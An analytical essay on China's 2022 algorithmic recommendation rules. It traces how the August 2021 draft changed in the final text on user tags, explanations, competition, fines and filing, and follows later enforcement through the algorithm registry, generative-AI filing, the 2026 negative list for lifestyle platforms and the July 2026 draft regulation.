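Article 13 requires services that carry news to hold a news licence and bars them from generating fake news or distributing news from organisations outside a range set by the state. For an app like Toutiao, which drew on other people's articles, the last condition limits what the algorithm can recommend. Little of this was new law. In DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), Graham Webster noted that the fake-news ban parallels an article in the 2019 audio and video rule, and companies were to obtain the licence "according to the law", meaning under existing requirements. The new duty in Article 6 to curb "harmful" information also has a precedent in the CAC's December 2019 content rule, which told platforms to resist material that was undesirable but legal.

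Article 19, on older users, had no counterpart in the draft. It requires providers to consider what older people need when they travel, see a doctor, shop or deal with paperwork, and to detect and handle information connected with telephone and online fraud. Wang Limei, a law professor quoted by *China Electronics News*, saw the articles on minors and older people as an attempt to turn the slogan of "technology for good" into concrete business requirements. Apart from the fraud requirement, however, Article 19 is too general for compliance to be checked. The drafters also added fraud prevention to the management systems that Article 7 requires of every provider. This addition would suit the police ministry (MPS), but no published account credits the ministry with it.

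The drafters added an ethics review to Article 7 because they wanted companies to take the ethics of technology more seriously, according to the March 2022 commentary from the Cyberspace Administration of China. The commentary calls for some caution because it evidently relies partly on the August draft. It quotes Article 8 in the draft's wording and at one point cites the article on grading by its old number.

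Article 7 uses the same Chinese term for the ethics review, 科技伦理审查, as point 4 of the Guiding Opinions. The CAC's official explanation of the Provisions, as quoted in a legal commentary that CSIS translated, also repeats almost word for word a sentence from the opening of the Guiding Opinions, about algorithms disturbing the order of communication, the market and society. Officials were clearly drawing on the Guiding Opinions when they presented the Provisions, which makes it more likely, but does not prove, that the ethics review came from the Guiding Opinions.

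The Provisions did not, however, adopt the call for companies to disclose optimisation objectives and decision criteria. Article 16 even narrowed the draft slightly, adding the word "main" to the requirement that companies publish an algorithm's operating mechanisms.

The drafters also did not specify who should carry out an ethics review or what would count as failing one. In another article translated by CSIS, an IT specialist doubted that regulators could tell whether a company had really audited its algorithm. If an app shows illegal material, the content check has obviously failed, but a recommendation system's effects appear only as statistical patterns across many users over a long time. An inspector would therefore have trouble telling a careful audit from a nominal one.

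### Weaker duties towards users

Article 10 of the draft barred providers from creating discriminatory or biased user tags. The final text bans only tags based on keywords for illegal or harmful information. If a loan app tagged everyone from a poor county as unreliable and used the tag to decide which offers to show them, the tag itself might well have breached the draft. The final Article 10 would permit the tag, though Article 21 could still apply if the company used it to set unfair prices.

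The legal commentary translated by CSIS says "discriminatory" and "biased" were deleted because they were too broad and elastic, and that the narrower ban is more lenient and easier to apply. This reading is plausible, but it comes from outside experts rather than the drafters. Vagueness can't be the whole explanation, since the drafters kept "positive energy" and "mainstream value orientation", which are no more precise. The commentary's examples of bad tags involve pornography, vulgarity and the worship of money, so the remaining text of Article 10 protects the content environment more than it protects people from prejudice. Yet the official explanation lists algorithmic discrimination first among the problems that made the rule necessary.

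The final text also dropped users' right to revise their tags. Article 15 of the draft had let them "choose, revise or delete" any tag used for recommendations, whereas Article 17 lets them choose or delete tags aimed at their personal characteristics. In its March commentary, the CAC said the wording "select or delete" reflects the interests of multiple parties, but did not name them. Companies are the obvious candidates, because users who can rewrite tags can feed false data into a company's system. The change makes little practical difference, because users can still delete a tag that no longer suits them.

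The change to explanations could matter more. In the draft, a user who believed that an algorithm had a major influence on their rights could demand an explanation and a remedy. In the final text, a provider whose algorithm has such an influence must explain it and bear liability "according to the law". The user's belief is no longer enough to trigger these duties, and the provider's liability depends on other laws. Sheehan's summary of the Provisions lists an explanation among users' new rights, which fits the August draft better than the final text. People can still demand an explanation of automated decisions that have a major effect on them under Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law. The drafters may have wanted to leave the matter to that higher law, which had taken effect two weeks before they adopted the text.

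The drafters did not change the requirement that apps let users turn off personalised recommendations, and its weaknesses remained. It said only that the option had to be "convenient". Around the time the rule took effect, the IT specialist tried the new settings on the question-and-answer site Zhihu and the shopping app Taobao. The major apps had added the option, but even someone looking for it needed a while to find it. On Zhihu, turning off personalisation limited one page of the app to at most three new items a day. The specialist suggested requiring users' express permission before personalisation starts, which would have removed the incentive to hide the off switch.

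Under the draft of Article 12, providers "shall" take measures against repetitive feeds and opaque rankings, but in the final text the state only "encourages" them to do so. (One of these measures is removing duplicate content, or 内容去重. DigiChina translates it as "content de-weighting", but 重, which can mean "weight", here means "duplicate".) A company may therefore leave out what the legal commentary regards as a safeguard against information cocoons. The experts who told *China Electronics News* that platforms must now open their algorithmic "black boxes" were too optimistic, because they relied partly on the now voluntary measures in Article 12, and the compulsory disclosure in Article 16 covers only the basics.

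Deleting the six-month minimum for keeping logs probably made less difference, because Article 28 requires providers to keep network logs according to the law, and the Cybersecurity Law sets its own six-month minimum. However, the draft had referred specifically to logs of the recommendation service, and a general network log may not show why a user saw a particular item. Companies may therefore be able to keep less of the evidence an inspector would most want.

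Some changes favoured users. Article 22 requires companies to state how they handle complaints and how long a reply will take, and to report the outcome. Article 30 lets anyone report a breach to the authorities. The drafters also replaced the ban on leading users into "high-value consumption" with one on "excessive consumption". The new wording presumably covers an app that keeps a poor customer making small purchases, but not one that persuades a rich customer to buy one expensive watch. "Excessive" is still undefined, but it describes the harm better than "high-value" did.

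### Competition and delivery work

Article 15 of the final text bans monopolistic and unfair competition. The article and the word "monopolistic" are new, but Article 13 of the CAC's draft had already banned unfair competition, along with self-preferencing (when a platform ranks its own products above its rivals') and traffic hijacking (when it diverts users who were heading for another service), as DigiChina's translation also shows. Webster and Sheehan both nonetheless present the ban as an addition to the final text. Sheehan thinks SAMR most likely asked for it in return for signing, as part of the bargaining the CAC uses to win other agencies' support.

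The drafters widened one ban and dropped two specific ones. The August draft banned unfair competition only when a company committed it by interfering with what users saw, for example by manipulating search results. Article 15 of the final text covers any use of algorithms to restrict other internet services unreasonably or to disrupt their normal operation. Traffic hijacking could still fall under this ban. Self-preferencing is less certain, since a shopping site that lists its own brand first does not obviously disrupt anyone else's service.

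Sheehan's inference about SAMR is therefore weaker than it first appears, though still reasonable. SAMR cannot have introduced competition into the text by joining as a signatory, because the draft that the CAC published under its name alone already covered it. SAMR may have commented on the draft before publication, or the CAC may have written the first version unprompted. But a dedicated article in the language of competition law looks like the work of a competition authority. The inference is also consistent with SAMR's absence from the signatories of the CAC's next algorithm rule, the November 2022 regulation on synthetic media, which MIIT and the MPS did sign.

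Article 20, on workers, was Article 17 in the draft, although Sheehan lists it among the additions. The drafters only replaced a general duty to protect workers' rights with a duty to protect their lawful rights "such as" pay, rest and holidays. Delivery riders could now cite a binding rule that mentions rest, but the article still set no minimum delivery time.

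## Penalties, filing and enforcement since March 2022

The August 2021 draft set fines of 5,000 to 30,000 yuan, which the drafters raised to between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) in the final text. The CAC had little room to propose higher fines in August. Creemers explained in DigiChina's collection of expert comments that since 1996 ministries had been limited to fines of 30,000 yuan for business-related breaches of their own rules. He expected the limit to rise because the legislature had recently revised the Administrative Penalty Law.

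The State Council set a new limit on fines created by ministries on 15 November 2021, the day before the CAC adopted the Provisions. Its notice, *国务院关于进一步贯彻实施《中华人民共和国行政处罚法》的通知* (2021), lets a ministry set fines of up to 100,000 yuan where no law or State Council regulation yet covers the matter, or up to 200,000 yuan for breaches that harm people's lives, health or financial security. Higher fines need the State Council's approval. The CAC's new maximum matches the general limit of 100,000 yuan, which suggests that it came from the notice, although the notice does not mention the Provisions. If so, officials either knew the figure in advance or changed the text between the November meeting and the signing on 31 December.

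The new maximum fine of 100,000 yuan is still tiny for a large platform. SAMR's 2021 fine implies that Alibaba's domestic sales for 2019 were about 455 billion yuan, or 100,000 yuan roughly every seven seconds.

Under Article 31, officials handling an ordinary case must first issue a warning or public criticism and set a deadline for correcting the problem. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, they order it to suspend information updates and fine it. For a news or video app, the suspension would be a heavier penalty than the fine, because users would find nothing new. The company may also face police penalties and prosecution if its conduct breaks public-order or criminal law.

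The drafters added a condition to Article 31 after the August text. The article's penalties, including fines of up to 100,000 yuan, apply only where no law or State Council regulation already sets a penalty. A company that mishandles personal data, for example, faces the much larger fines in the privacy law. The Cybersecurity Law, as amended from 1 January 2026, allows fines of up to 10 million yuan, according to Lusheng Law Firm's *Revisions to Cybersecurity Law Completed*.

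### Which duties carry a fine

Both versions divide companies' duties into those whose breach officials can punish directly and those they must enforce through other legislation. The drafters moved several duties from one group to the other, as a comparison of the Chinese texts shows.

| Duty | August 2021 draft | Provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Offering an off switch or a non-personalised version | Other legislation | Fine |
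| Explaining algorithms with a major effect on users | Other legislation | Fine |
| Letting users manage their tags | Fine | Fine |
| Filing an algorithm | Fine | Fine |
| Showing approved content on front pages and trending lists | Fine | Other legislation |
| Avoiding unfair competition | Fine | Other legislation |
| Removing duplicates and explaining rankings | Fine | None, as now voluntary |
| Protecting minors and workers; fair prices | Other legislation | Other legislation |

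Users benefited from the first two changes. Although the final text weakened their right to an explanation, a company can now be fined for failing to give one when the law requires it. The requirement to provide an off switch is easier to enforce, because an inspector can open an app and look for it.

The change to front pages is more surprising, because official values were so important to the CAC. But the drafters may have seen no need for a second penalty, since the CAC's December 2019 content rule already covered trending lists and Article 32 of the Provisions lets officials use other departmental rules as well as laws. Referring competition cases to other legislation allows heavier punishment, such as the penalties Alibaba and Meituan received in 2021.

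### The registry in operation

The drafters also relaxed the filing deadlines. The final Chinese text gives companies ten working days to report a change, up from five in the draft. It also lets them cancel a filing up to twenty working days after a service closes, whereas the draft required them to do so at least thirty working days before.

In August 2022 the CAC published the first thirty filings, which covered algorithms from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Meituan. Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium China, said she knew of no other country with a public list like this (McGregor, 2022, *China’s Big Tech built some of the world’s most powerful algorithms*).

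The entries contained very little, usually six short answers on a single page. Weibo described its list of trending searches roughly as a formula that adds up how much people search for, discuss and spread a topic, then multiplies the total by a coefficient for interaction. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, remark that someone who knew nothing about Weibo's system could have guessed this. Without the value of the coefficient or a definition of "interaction", a reader cannot work out why one topic ranks above another.

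Companies had to give the CAC more information about their algorithms than it published. Sheehan and Du found screenshots of the filing forms in the registry's user manual. Companies had to name every dataset used to train a model, whether open-source or built in-house, and say where the data came from. They also had to state whether the algorithm used biometric or other personal information, and upload a self-assessment of its security. Other forms had headings such as "Algorithm Strategy", but the manual did not show their contents.

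By December 2022, Sheehan and Du had concluded that companies apparently did not have to give the government their algorithms' code. Some observers had expected the government to obtain it, which Schaefer called "a big question mark" that August. Sheehan and Du compare the filings to model cards, the short public descriptions that some AI developers write for their models. Model cards focus on performance, often including how well a model works for different groups of people, while the Chinese forms focus on security. The public cannot see the self-assessments, and the registry would not help a woman who suspects that a job site shows her worse vacancies than it shows men.

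The officials who read the private filings may not have understood them fully either. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting at which ByteDance employees resorted to metaphors and simplified language to explain their work to the CAC. This is only one anecdote, but it fits Sheehan's account that the CAC relies on outside experts for technical detail. He and Du still thought the registry was a useful beginning, because officials could use it to learn what they did not know and then demand more information.

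Schaefer described half of the rule as forward-looking consumer rights and half as tighter control of content. This roughly matches the number of articles, with ten in the chapter on information services and seven in the chapter on users' rights, although the first also covers matters such as ethics reviews and competition. Outsiders can check compliance with some requirements easily, such as whether an app lets users turn off recommendations or what appears on its front page, but a customer who suspects unfair pricing needs to know what other people paid.

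### From filing to something like a licence

The CAC soon extended the filing duty to other kinds of AI. Its regulation on synthetic media took effect in January 2023. Companies that offer synthetic media services and those that supply the technology must both file if the service can shape opinion or mobilise people, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), an overview of China's AI rules by the law firm Han Kun. In July 2023 the CAC and six ministries issued interim measures on generative AI, which took effect on 15 August, as the law firm Zhong Lun noted in its comparison of the draft and final texts. *Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions*, a guide by the consultancy Asia Growth Partners, traces the filing duty in both sets of rules back to the Provisions.

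A company can launch a recommendation service, such as a news feed, before filing. For chatbots open to the public, the CAC has in practice expected a security assessment and a filing before launch, and it examines how the model answers sensitive questions. A company cannot safely open a chatbot to the public if the CAC does not accept its filing, so the filing works much like a licence, although the rules do not use that term.

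This system was still growing in late 2025, when the CAC announced that another 73 generative AI services had completed filing and 35 had completed registration, according to Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025). Registration is a lighter procedure for services that run on a model another company has already filed. Draft rules on digital virtual humans, which were open for comment until 6 May 2026, would also require algorithm filing and security assessments (Digital Watch's *China closes consultation on digital virtual human services*). Regulators still write separate rules for each technology and keep reusing the filing duty from the Provisions.

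### Riders and prices after 2024

The articles on workers and prices had neither precise standards nor fines of their own. From November 2024 to February 2025, the four agencies that signed the Provisions ran a joint campaign against algorithm abuses. Its targets included price discrimination and the treatment of delivery riders, which the Provisions had covered for more than two years.

In January 2026 the CAC issued a more specific document, a trial "negative list" of algorithm practices that companies should avoid. It applies to "lifestyle service platforms", which include food delivery, ride-hailing, freight, online shopping, travel and ticketing. On 3 February the CAC held a meeting to press for the list's implementation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China deployed trial implementation of negative list of algorithms*. Representatives of 19 major platforms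 attended (MLex, *China tightens algorithm oversight of lifestyle platforms with new push*, 2026). Local regulators then told companies to inspect and correct their own systems.

The CAC reported the first results on 8 May. Fourteen platforms had taken 63 measures and made 139 commitments, according to TechNode's *China orders major tech platforms to tighten algorithm rules* (2026). The main ones, according to Xinhua's *China pledges to step up algorithm governance on lifestyle service platforms* (2026), included promises by several platforms not to assign orders according to a rider's or driver's sex, age or record of accepting orders. Platforms also allowed more flexible delivery times and had largely stopped fining riders for lateness. These changes directly address the time pressure that *Renwu* described in 2020 and are much more specific than Article 20 of the Provisions.

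The commitments on prices are also more precise than Article 21. Platforms promised not to charge people different prices for the same product under identical conditions because of their browsing history, purchasing power, past spending, preferences or willingness to pay. A hotel site that quotes a regular guest 500 yuan and a newcomer 450 for the same room would break this promise if it based the difference on the guest's past bookings. But the site could still argue that a discount for new customers is a separate condition of sale.

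All these results come from the CAC and the companies, and they include no independent figures on riders' accidents, delivery times or pay, or on the prices customers were charged. The CAC admitted that some platforms had corrected only selected problems, and that some would not act until their competitors did. Delivery companies have a reason to wait, because one that gives its riders ten more minutes may lose customers to a rival that does not. A binding minimum delivery time for every company would remove that risk, but the reported commitments do not include one.

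The CAC said it would carry out special inspections if necessary and that serious offenders would face penalties under existing laws and regulations. Xinhua's report on the results mentions no fines. Authorities have punished algorithm-related conduct under legislation other than the Provisions. In a case that SAMR published on 31 January 2026 as an example of unfair competition, market regulators in Xinxiang fined a company for disrupting a platform's review algorithm (Digital Policy Alert's *Xinxiang Municipal Market Supervision Bureau fined Jiayou Network Technology*).

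Draft amendments to the E-Commerce Law, released in July 2026, may soon give officials stronger penalties for online platforms. They include fines of up to 5 percent of turnover for particularly serious violations, according to MLex's *China unveils draft e-commerce law revision with 5% turnover fines* (2026). The Provisions leave unfair pricing to other legislation, so these fines could apply to it if the final amendments cover the practice.

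### The July 2026 draft regulation

On 3 July 2026 the CAC also published a draft revision of the Measures on the Management of Internet Information Services, a State Council regulation from 2000 and one of the legal bases of the Provisions. According to its notice, the CAC wrote the draft with MIIT and the MPS, and this was the second public consultation. The revision would expand the regulation from 27 articles to 94 and add duties from dozens of narrower rules, including those on recommendation algorithms and generative AI (MLex's *China proposes unified internet rules covering AI, platforms, content services* (2026)). Comments closed on 2 August, and the text was apparently still a draft in early December 2026.

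Much of the draft's content on algorithms resembles the Provisions. 央视新闻's *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster, describes a ban on using illegal or harmful keywords as user tags that closely follows Article 10 of the Provisions. The draft also repeats the ban on manipulating rankings and trending searches, but it forbids companies to "disrupt" online opinion by such methods, whereas the verb in Article 14 is "influence". The new verb fits much better with companies' duty to promote approved content.

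The draft also covers traffic hijacking, which the drafters had removed from the Provisions in 2021, in an article mainly about people who run many accounts at once. It would bar companies from forcing users to accept AI-based services. It also promises more protection for workers whose jobs depend directly on platforms, but the official summary, published by Yicai, does not explain how they would be protected.

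The summary gives no fine amounts either, but it describes a blacklist of serious offenders. Officials could restrict companies on the list or ban them from providing internet services. Officials could also stop a platform from registering new users, as the broadcasting regulator did with new uploaders on Toutiao and Kuaishou in 2018.

The 100,000-yuan ceiling on fines set by ministries' rules does not apply to State Council regulations. Under the 2021 notice, ministries that wanted to keep such fines long term were to seek a law or regulation. If the State Council adopts the draft, its penalties would replace those in Article 31 of the Provisions wherever the two overlap, because Article 31 applies only where no law or State Council regulation sets the penalty. The CAC would not have to amend the Provisions first.
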